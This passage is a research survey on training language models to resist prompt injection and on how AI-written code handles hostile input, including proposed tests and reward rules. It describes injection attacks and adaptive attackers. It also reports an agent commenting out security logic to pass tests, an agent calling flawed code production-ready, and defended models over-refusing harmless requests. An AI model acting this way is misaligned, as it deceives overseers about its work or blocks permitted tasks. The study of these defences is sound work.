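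Designers can restrict the language of messages when both the sender and the receiver are machines. According to LangSec, Hugo O'Connor presented CBCL, a language for messages between AI agents, at the 2026 workshop. It stays deterministic context-free even when the agents extend it at runtime. Nobody can impose such a restriction on emails and web pages, so developers have tried to train models to make the distinction themselves.

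### Teaching a ranking of sources

Chat systems already use special tokens to mark who supplied each message. A well-written library can stop anyone from forging those tokens in outside text, but the tokens only label the text. The model's training determines whether it ignores a command inside a web page.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed training models to give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then text from tools and web pages. The paper compared prompt injection to SQL injection.

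"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split into parts placed at different levels of the hierarchy, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Every instruction in a web page or tool result counted as conflicting, so the model learned to ignore it.

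GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust by up to 63% on the main tests and 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. But it became worse at answering harmless questions about its system message and following harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI study, state the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of source *i*, counting down from the most trusted. Then

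Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer requires valid JSON and the user asks for Italian. The model should satisfy both by writing JSON that contains Italian text. If a web page then contains an instruction not to reply in JSON, no response can satisfy all three, and the model should ignore the page's instruction.

Taken literally, this rule is too permissive. A planted request to send a copy of the answer to a stranger may not conflict with anything the developer or user has said, so the rule would allow it. The 2024 training avoided this problem by teaching the model to ignore all instructions from web pages, including useful ones.

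### Two trained defences

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning. They chose easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that a failure probably meant the model had obeyed the wrong source. During training, another model kept revising its attacks against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and a short Python program scored each response. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also uses programs. It pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce the preferred and rejected answers.

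GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, whose attacks are fixed in advance, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The model's science and maths scores hardly changed, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, used preference pairs instead. They took an ordinary request with some accompanying data and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. The preferred answer *g* does what the user asked, and the rejected answer *r* obeys the inserted instruction. For an input *x*, training minimises

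L = −log σ(β log [P(*g* | *x*) / P₀(*g* | *x*)] − β log [P(*r* | *x*) / P₀(*r* | *x*)]),

where P₀ is the model before training, β controls how strongly training responds to changes from it, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At first both ratios equal 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

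The results below come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Chen and colleagues set out to improve an earlier method, SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 14.7% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 26.7% | 89.7% |
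| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 87.6% |

Qwen's results are the better guide to how the defence affects task completion. Llama completed more tasks after training partly because it stopped repeating tool calls and writing calls that could not run. Chen and colleagues could not explain that improvement and did not see it in the other models they tested.

### When suspicion becomes a shortcut

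SecAlign's 0% attack rate is less impressive given the last column. Its training examples always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, a model with this flaw returned an empty reply.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by placing about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning and replacing old training answers from another model with answers from the model they were training. On Llama, either change alone left task completion at 15.5%, and the two together raised it to 84.5%.

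After the new training, Llama got better at working with commands in its data, because it could now treat them as content. When the task was to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it succeeded 19.8% of the time before training and 78.9% afterwards.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found similar shortcuts by putting two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6%. Before training, it refused the second 2.3% of the time. They also tested filters that screen text before a model sees it. One filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Removing those words lowered the rejection rate only to 47.7%, so most of the difference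 came from something else in the prompts.

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent excessive refusal by including training examples in which a harmless request looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer had said was not confidential, and counting a refusal as a failure. When they left these examples out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

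A model can also resist an attack but do worse at the user's task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was hijacked in 8.4% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 33.8%. Yet Haiku's task score fell by 22.4 points under attack, compared with 14.9 for GPT-4o mini. Haiku may have abandoned tasks when it detected something suspicious, or the planted text may have interfered with its work.

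### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks mostly tests whether a defence recognises attacks like those its designers knew about. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) started with selected existing test cases on which every attack had failed, then generated new cases. On the new cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against both an undefended model and SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model. The two may have started from different base models, so the equal rates don't show that SecAlign's training had no effect. With CaMeL, which uses the surrounding system to restrict what an agent can do, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

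Real attackers can also revise an attack after seeing it fail. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the strongest attack against each of several defences on a small Qwen model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected for vulnerability.

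Their explanation is that most defences check whether outside text looks like an attack, and an attacker can always change how it looks. He and colleagues instead trained the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which an attacker can't rewrite. This resembles the LangSec advice to define acceptable inputs rather than list bad ones, since such a list is never complete. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average attack success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another.

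Meta-SecAlign did much worse against attackers with access to the model's internals. On a test of simple instruction-following, these attacks on Llama succeeded 98.1% of the time before training and 47.1% afterwards. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, with bounties for success. Attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training, 11.7% after it, and 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked the responses. The tasks were of the same types as those in training, so the defence might do worse on other types.

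Frontier models have quickly become better at resisting attacks, but their scores depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, the chance after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the first 25 would nearly always have succeeded, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

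In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its Claude Opus 5 model that included tests of prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

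Stronger attackers still get through. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as an automated attacker against a range of models. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust defender, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget.

Ordinary code can protect a system better than the model can when the rule is simple. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences for keeping secrets against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's own code, which examined each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can search a response for a known secret, but there is no comparably simple test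 for whether the user would have wanted to send a particular email.

### From reading to writing code

None of these studies tests whether a model trained to distrust what it reads also writes stricter code. Wallace, Guo, Chen and their colleagues looked for side effects on abilities such as general knowledge, chat and tool use, but did not run exploit tests on programs the models wrote.

Some transfer is plausible. Guo and colleagues trained mainly on simple rules about wording, format and secrecy, yet their model also got better at following a written safety policy, with unsafe responses falling from 6.6% to 0.7%. But ignoring a planted sentence is a different skill from writing a path check. The training also labels the untrusted text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no protection when an agent has to work out for itself which input to trust. A model writing a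 download function usually has to do that, because nothing in the request labels the file name as hostile.

In another respect, the coding problem is easier. A model reading a web page has to judge each new piece of text, so an attacker can keep trying until it misjudges one. When writing a program, the model can often write an exact check once, and repeated attempts won't make a correct check give a wrong answer. The success rates of adaptive attacks on models are therefore weak evidence of how secure a suspicious model's code would be.

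Overcorrection is more likely to carry over to code. A coding model rewarded only when its code blocks attacks could learn to reject any input containing an apostrophe, just as SecAlign's model learned to ignore the last instruction. Chen and colleagues have released the weights of their defended Llama model, so researchers could run CWEval on it and on the original model to see whether training a model to distrust text affects the code it writes.

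## What observers report about AI-written code in use

Programmers who use coding models every day often complain that the models write too many defensive checks. Much of this extra code protects programs from crashing. Exploit tests still repeatedly find too few checks, and most of the missing ones would have protected against attackers.

### The complaint

An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails, such as opening a missing file. If no code catches it, the program stops or at least abandons what it was doing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained on X that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", even unlikely ones, and wondered what the labs were doing to them in reinforcement learning. Another user replied that models even insert fake values so that a function can never fail.

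Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, writes in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that models respond to a local failure with a local defence and "add fallbacks instead of making bad states impossible". If a program sometimes finds malformed records in its own files, Ronacher would change the code that writes the records so that it cannot produce malformed ones. A model tends to leave that code alone and handle each malformed record as it turns up. The model may keep checking for the error even after someone has made it impossible. Alexis King's types are meant to remove such redundant checks.

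Ronacher thinks the problem gets worse when an agent runs in a loop without supervision. Each round adds another small defence, and the program becomes harder to understand while looking more robust. This is one experienced programmer's judgement, and Ronacher says it is partly a matter of taste.

### How a fallback helps an attacker

Suppose an online shop stores prices in several currencies, and each order names a product and a currency. A model asked for the price lookup might write this:

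```python
def price(product, currency):
    try:
        row = db.execute(
            "SELECT amount FROM prices WHERE product = ? AND currency = ?",
            (product, currency),
        ).fetchone()
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Price lookup failed, using 0")
        return 0
```

The function can return a price of zero to an attacker, even though it looks careful. Its parameterised query resists SQL injection, and almost nothing can make it crash. But if an attacker orders product 17 in the currency `XXX`, the query runs normally and finds no row, so `row` is empty and `row[0]` raises an exception. The last lines catch the exception and return 0. Unless a later check refuses a price of zero, the shop ships the product for free.

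This is permissive parsing. The shop accepts a small set of currencies that doesn't include `XXX`, but the function replaces the invalid input with a guess, so an attacker can choose when the guess applies. The function also returns the same result for a free product, an unknown currency and a broken database. If the database goes offline, honest customers may also shop for free until somebody reads the log.

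Deleting the error handling would make the function safer. The exception would then stop only that order, and in most web frameworks the customer would see an error page while the server kept serving everyone else. Checking the currency first and returning a clear message would be even better.

Preventing crashes can also defend against attackers. If one malformed request could stop the whole server, somebody would send it repeatedly. But the server can keep running by catching the exception at its outer edge and rejecting the request, so it doesn't need to make up a price.

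A similar flaw appeared in OpenClaw, an AI assistant program. One of its chat plugins had a setting that restricted access to a list of approved users, but when the list was empty, the plugin let in anyone who could message it. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, attributes the flaw to code from Claude Code.

Some researchers consider the same style a strength. *AppForge* (2025) presents an Android app by GPT-5 as an example of proactive defensive programming. Among other precautions, the code turns a missing search term into an empty string. That is sensible in a search box, but in a filter that controls which records a user may see, an empty string might match every record.

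Models can be too lenient even when the task is to reject something. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), models added checks that raise exceptions, and the most common type of false positive was a check that let too much through. In one class, a video post could hold either embed code or a video file, but not both. The original code rejected a file whenever the embed code was set, even to an empty string. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote a check that ignored empty strings, so it allowed a file alongside an empty embed code. The example test used "something" as the embed code, which did not indicate how to treat an empty string.

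Code that receives a silent default rarely recovers from it. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents that called online services which sometimes return an empty result when an error would be more accurate. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty result. The agent tried another value in 11 of those and never recovered the missing data. Most of the answers included caveats, which an ordinary program would not add if it received a price of 0. Even so, 41% of the silent failures produced a false negative.

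### Measurements of unnecessary defence

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of excessive caution. It uses 200 pairs of tasks in real software projects. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one fact that makes some precaution unnecessary. For example, the project might show that its type system already excludes invalid input. Eight models attempted every task three times, and a language model judged whether each run included the precaution. The judge's verdicts matched human labels 96.5% of the time on a held-out sample.

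With the fact present, the models still took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs. The kind of fact made a large difference:

| What the added fact establishes | Precaution taken without the fact | Precaution taken with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Somebody or something else handles the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has said how much checking to do | 78.5% | 26.4% |
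| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The models mostly adjusted when the user's request was enough to show that they should. They adjusted much less in the upper two rows, where the evidence was usually in the project itself. This is a bad sign for treating inputs as hostile by default, which requires a model to work out from the code where data comes from and what other code has already checked. However, the benchmark counts backups, repeated tests and requests for confirmation as well as checks in code, and it does not include attacks on the finished programs.

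Ronacher's impression that models are getting worse fits some of these results. Claude Opus 5 took unnecessary precautions in 58.7% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 22.2%, compared with 11.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models improved slightly, from 25.5% for GPT-5.5 to between 18.2% and 21.0% for the three versions of GPT-5.6.

Twenty developers also rated 800 of the successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. They would have accepted 78% of the results unchanged when there were no unnecessary precautions, but only 38% when there were.

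Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used static analysers to look for problems in public projects before and after each of 302,579 committed changes that carried the signature of an AI tool. The most common finding was broad exception handling, code that catches every kind of error at once, with 41,374 cases. The most common security finding was possible path traversal, with 8,677 cases.

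Both complaints appear in the same collection of code. Claude Code changed how the web archiving program ArchiveBox loads stored information about a page. If the file was unreadable, the new code did nothing and continued. Somebody fixed this within hours. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that inserted a table name from the user directly into a database query, and that flaw remained for several weeks.

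These counts are rough. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the findings were real issues. Even a real issue may not be exploitable, since the path rule can flag code that no attacker can reach. Human Python programmers have also long used broad exception handling, so its place at the top of the list does not show that models do it more than people do.

### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

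The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning penalises crashes and failed tests, so models learn to avoid both whatever the consequences. The price function shows how this could happen. Suppose training uses five tests, and the fifth places an order in a currency missing from the test database but checks only that the shop records an order. The version that returns 0 passes all five tests, while a version that raises an exception passes four, so training favours returning 0.

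If the fifth test expected an error instead, the scores would be reversed. Whether reinforcement learning produces this habit therefore depends on how many tests require a program to fail properly.

Some evidence suggests that such tests are scarce. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code that agents had proposed for real projects. In Java, tests missed 86% of the added lines inside exception-handling blocks but only 16% of ordinary assignments, though there were just 43 such exception-handling lines. In Python, where the sample was much larger, tests missed 81% of the exception-handling lines but also 63% of assignments. A wrong fallback in one of these blocks would usually not cause a test to fail. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions still passed the task's tests.

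*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an incident from coding-tool issue trackers in which an agent commented out security logic to get around failing tests.

This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but none of it comes from observing a model during training. Karpathy's post was a joke that included a guess, and he began it by saying that he did not know what the labs were doing. Models could also have learned the habit from public code, or from instruction tuning that rewarded thorough-looking answers. Luo and colleagues suggest that models may extend careful, self-checking behaviour past the point where it is useful. To separate these causes, researchers would have to count swallowed errors in the same model's code before and after reinforcement learning.

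### Invented fields in tool calls

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) makes a more detailed argument about training, based on a bug seen with Pi, a coding agent that works with models from several companies. To change a file, the model sends Pi a JSON message with the old text and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that Pi does not define, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these messages and asked the model to try again.

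Older Claude models did not do this, and neither did the OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tested. The failing models had clearly worked out the right edits, because the old and new text was correct to the last byte in every invalid message Ronacher inspected. Short, fresh requests never triggered the fault, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's long session. The problem disappeared with Anthropic's strict mode, which seems to stop the model from producing fields the tool's specification does not list.

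Ronacher suspects that the newer models were trained with a more forgiving receiver. Anthropic's Claude Code accepts several names for the same field, repairs broken character codes and silently discards unknown fields. If training used Claude Code or something like it, a malformed message would still have completed the task and earned the reward, so training would have done little to stop the model from adding fields. That would be a version of the protocol decay that Thomson and Schinazi describe, with a language model sending the malformed messages.

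Claude Code's source shows that the released product is lenient. It does not show what Anthropic used in training, and Ronacher presents the link as a hypothesis. The hypothesis also covers the format. Claude Code's edit messages have one optional field and Pi's have none, so a model accustomed to that field may make up a name for it.

`requireUnique` seems to limit the change to cases where the old text appears only once, so a receiver that discards it as an unknown field could make an edit that the message was meant to prevent. Strict receivers can be inconvenient, though, and Ronacher has also worked on lenient ones. The developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a parser that Ronacher had Claude write in 2025 to accept the faulty XML that models often produce.

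The bug affects the messages models send, not the parsers they write. It gives some reason to think that a forgiving training environment can make models sloppy, but it does not show that these models write forgiving code.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The Georgia Tech tracker looks for AI-written code behind published vulnerabilities. Vibe Security Radar describes the method, which in outline has four steps:

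1. Collect public security advisories and find the change that fixed each flaw.
2. Use the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines.
3. Check that earlier change for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model judge whether the change really caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026 the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. Georgia Tech SSLab rated 43 of them high or critical. Many involve hostile input. In one OpenClaw flaw, the program put an external identifier directly into a file path, so an attacker could write files outside the temporary folder. In another, it failed to check symbolic links before writing. Both flaws resemble the report download's problems. In a PDF tool, a compressed file could cause resource exhaustion. Other entries, such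 as a physical attack on an encryption library, have nothing to do with input handling.

Recorded cases are rising quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the tracker had found only about 18 in all of 2025. More AI-written code, more developers leaving signatures in place and more scrutiny of popular projects could each produce this rise, even if the code itself were improving.

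The method misses AI-written code that has no signature, and it can analyse only the roughly 24% of advisories that have a public fix. Hanqing Zhao, from the project, calls the count a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao cites OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and has over 300 advisories, only about 20 of which carry clear signs of AI. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates that the real total is 5 to 10 times higher. Those 20 or so cases make up more than a quarter of the 74 that the tracker had confirmed at the time, so one heavily studied project has a large influence on the results.

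Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Georgia Tech reports that Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases, partly because they leave the clearest traces, but *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) calls Copilot nearly invisible in project histories. The reports probably differ because Copilot's autonomous agent signs its work, while suggestions that a programmer accepts in an editor usually leave no trace. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also found that relying on one kind of signature can miss most of an agent's work. Signatures can also be wrong. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that developers supply this information themselves and that an AI tool's name may also be a person's.

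### What is missing without a comparison

The tracker's count cannot show whether AI-written code is more vulnerable than human code, because nobody knows how much of the code AI tools wrote. Its 78 cases, which are an undercount, make up about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories with a known fix. If AI tools had written 0.1% of the code behind those advisories, they would have caused seven times their share of the flaws, but if they had written 10%, they would have caused only about a fourteenth of their share.

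Other collections have the same limitation. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) analysed 7,703 files that their developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. CodeQL found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of them, but many of the files may have contained nothing to attack, and there is no matching figure for human code. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures from 16,586 issue reports, 41 of them involving insecure practices. In one, an agent called its code ready for production although it contained 16 serious SQL injection flaws. People rarely file a report when an agent gets its queries right, so these numbers do not give a failure rate.

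Studies that compare agents with human programmers are less alarming, although they mostly measure other things. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' contributions were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found possible passwords or keys written into 3.3% of Claude Code's contributions and 0.5% of those from Codex and Cursor, with people in between at 2.2%.

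Even with a human comparison group, the comparison may not be fair. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) identified AI-written code with a trained detector instead of signatures. It found that AI wrote much of the tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. Some types of weakness were over-represented in the AI-written code, but the kind of work the models were given could explain part of this.

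People have also usually reviewed published code, and they may have added a missing check or removed one that looked excessive. But reviewers do not catch every flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security fixes often contained injection and path traversal flaws, and that projects accepted many of the fixes anyway.

The biggest gap for the question of defaults is that a project's history seldom records what the developer asked for. The developer may have given long security instructions to a model that wrote a safe download page, or told a model that left out the security check that only trusted colleagues would use the page.

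## How to test for and reward the assumption of hostile input

A project's history rarely shows who a developer expected to call a piece of code, but a researcher building a test can decide that in advance. The tests and reward rules proposed here would measure more directly than existing exploit tests whether a model treats input as hostile by default. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, but figures credited to a named study are real.

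### Testing acceptance against a grammar

Popular coding benchmarks deliberately leave out malformed input. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which extended two of them into HumanEval+ and MBPP+, added conditions such as `n > 0` to the tasks and discarded test inputs that violated them. A program's behaviour on such inputs can be undefined, so scoring it seemed unreasonable. This approach suits functions whose callers can be trusted to meet the conditions, as in Meyer's contracts. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, object that real software has to reject ill-formed input. Their benchmark, *ContractEval*, builds on the same two benchmarks, because a program can score highly on them without enforcing the conditions its task requires.

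A test of a recogniser has to measure two kinds of error:

- False rejection: the share of valid strings that the program refuses.
- False acceptance: the share of invalid strings that it lets through.

Suppose the report service lets customers request several files in one message, such as `2:q3.pdf,q4.pdf`. A written specification sets five rules for these messages, and a model produces this parser:

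```python
import re

def parse(message):
    count, rest = message.strip().split(":")
    names = rest.split(",")
    if int(count) != len(names) or len(set(names)) < len(names):
        raise ValueError("invalid request")
    if not all(re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9]{1,64}\.pdf", n) for n in names):
        raise ValueError("invalid request")
    return names
```

The test sends 500 valid messages and 500 near misses, which are strings that break exactly one rule. With 100 near misses for each rule, the (invented) results might look like this:

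| Rule | Example of a near miss | Accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The count is a single digit from 1 to 9 | `02:q3.pdf,q4.pdf` | 100 |
| The count equals the number of names | `3:q3.pdf,q4.pdf` | 0 |
| A name is lower-case letters and digits, then `.pdf` | `2:q3.pdf,../q4.pdf` | 0 |
| No name appears twice | `2:q3.pdf,q3.pdf` | 0 |
| Nothing comes before the count or after the last name | `2:q3.pdf,q4.pdf;` | 20 |

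The parser wrongly rejects 5 of the 500 valid messages (1%) because they contain names longer than 64 characters, a limit that the specification doesn't set. It also accepts 120 of the 500 near misses (24%), because Python's `int` reads `02` and `+2` as 2, and `strip` silently removes spaces and line breaks from the ends of the message. The code looks careful and would stop the path traversal attack, but both of these behaviours are permissive parsing.

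The breakdown by rule matters more than the 24%, which depends on the mix of near misses. If only 20 of the 500 had tested the first rule and 120 had tested each of the others, the same parser would have wrongly accepted about 9%. An attacker needs only one useful string, so neither figure is the chance of a break-in. A parser that accepted none of the 500 could still wrongly accept about 0.6% of strings of this kind.

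Good near misses take some work to find. Random strings nearly all fail at the first check, and *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) notes that samples from public sources tend to be valid but common. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) changes the grammar instead of the strings. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a standard that covers, among other things, how to pad data for a digital signature. The method alters one rule of the grammar, or several once single changes start to repeat, and has a language model write a script that generates inputs from the altered grammar. Some of those inputs may still be valid under the original grammar. For example, if the altered rule allows counts from 1 to 99, the script will produce plenty of messages with a count of 2. A recogniser built from the original grammar should therefore label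 every string before the test uses it.

A language model can also write near misses from a description of a rule. *Enhancing Protocol Fuzzing via LLM-Generated Semantic-Aware Mutators* (2026) does this for MQTT, a messaging protocol. One rule requires three further fields to follow if a certain flag is 1, so the model writes messages that set the flag but omit one of the fields.

An existing program is a poor substitute for the specification when labelling strings. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which scores the preconditions that models write, keeps an invalid input only if a reference program fails on it. This works for finding out what a program needs to run. But if the parser above were the reference, the test would discard every message that begins with `02`, and those are the messages on which the parser is most lenient.

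The test should also distinguish a refusal from a crash, since an attacker can use a crash to stop a service. *VerusEval* (2026), a test of model-written specifications, records the two separately because a crash reflects the program's behavior rather than the specification.

### Do two parsers from one model agree?

A second check doesn't require the researcher to know the correct answers. The model writes a parser for the same format in two separate sessions, and the researcher runs both parsers on the same 500 near misses. If each parser accepts 120, they could accept the same ones and never disagree, or accept entirely different ones and disagree on 240, or 48%. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the model has no consistent way of handling bad input.

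*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compares several programs sampled from one model. When two give different outputs for the same input, at least one must contain a bug. The study uses this comparison to choose between programs, which should agree on valid inputs. Malformed input reveals more about whether a model assumes hostile input, because programmers have traditionally felt free to guess when handling it.

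Such guesses can cause failures on the web. *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) compares how web servers read requests in HTTP/1.1, the most widely used version of the web's main protocol. Only senders have to follow the standard's formal grammar, and in nearly all cases receivers may interpret a malformed message however they like. Suppose a cache, which stores copies of pages, reads a request as asking for `/`, while the server behind it reads `/` followed by a tab. The server replies that no such page exists, and the cache then shows that error to everyone who visits the home page.

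Kallus and colleagues reported over 100 parsing bugs. Developers have fixed 68 of them, and the researchers consider 39 exploitable. Most disagreements between servers are harmless, so the researchers looked for "meaningful" and "durable" ones. A meaningful disagreement remains after allowing for choices that the standard leaves open, and a durable one remains after other servers along the way have cleaned up the message. A test of model-written parsers also needs to exclude disagreements that the standard allows. JSON, for example, does not define what should happen when an object contains the same key twice, so two parsers that treat it differently may both be correct.

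Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Both parsers might use `int`, and the comparison would then miss the leading zero completely. The ParDiff tool, which compares pairs of protocol parsers, has the same blind spot. Its developers later tried to avoid it. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers*, compare a parser with its written standard in four steps:

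1. A language model extracts the parsing code from the project into a function that only returns true or false.
2. It describes what that function accepts in a small formal language, and corrects the description whenever generated packets show that the function behaves differently.
3. It writes a second description from the text of the standard.
4. A comparison lists the differences, and a person decides which are bugs.

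Zheng and colleagues tested this on one protocol, which routers use to detect broken links. They found seven bugs, five of them previously unknown, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The method would work just as well on a parser that a model had just written, but a model that misread the standard while writing the parser might misread it the same way while checking the code.

### The same task with a different caller

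A model could do well on both checks by validating everything. The researcher can test whether it has a threat model by keeping the task the same and changing only where the data comes from.

In the public version, the model writes a web endpoint that receives a report's name from a visitor and returns the file. In the internal version, it writes a function whose parameter has the type `ReportName` from the earlier example. The project shows that creating a `ReportName` already rejects bad names. A model with a threat model should check the name at the endpoint and not repeat the check in the internal function. Three invented models show how to read the results:

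| Model | Checks the name at the endpoint | Repeats the check internally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| B | 85% | 10% | 75 points |
| C | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

An exploit test of the endpoint would rank A first. But A adds the check almost regardless of the caller, while B mostly adds it where it is needed. B still leaves 15% of its endpoints open, which is a more serious fault than A's redundant checks. The difference in how often a model adds the check from one caller to another can't rank the models by itself either, because it is the same for A and C.

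Running ordinary attacks won't reveal a redundant check, since bad names never reach the internal function. The researcher can forge a value that skips the check:

```python
fake = object.__new__(ReportName)
object.__setattr__(fake, "text", "../../etc/passwd")
read_report(fake)
```

If `read_report` tries to open the file, it relied on the type, which is correct in this test. If it refuses, it has its own check. The project should make clear that nobody can place symbolic links in the folder, because otherwise a `realpath` check next to `open` would be justified.

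Two further versions would catch a model that only reacts to words such as "public" and "internal". In one, the function receives a plain string from the company's own database, but customers can edit the field it comes from. In the other, the request describes an "internal tool", but the project's settings expose it to the internet. ParanoiaEval's paired tasks are the closest existing test, but they do not include attacks on the finished code.

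### What a reward should pay for

A reward can use the same measurements. Suppose a model in training writes three programs for one task. Each gets a score for function, the share of ordinary tests it passes, and a score for resistance, the share of attacks it stops. The permissive program scores 1.00 and 0.20. A program that rejects nearly everything scores 0.10 and 1.00, and a strict program scores 0.95 on both. With *F* for function and *R* for resistance, five possible rules give these rewards:

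| Reward | Permissive | Rejects nearly everything | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* alone | **1.00** | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| *R* alone | 0.20 | **1.00** | 0.95 |
| 0.6*F* + 0.4*R* | 0.68 | 0.46 | **0.95** |
| *F* × *R* | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.90** |
| *R* if *F* is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **0.95** |

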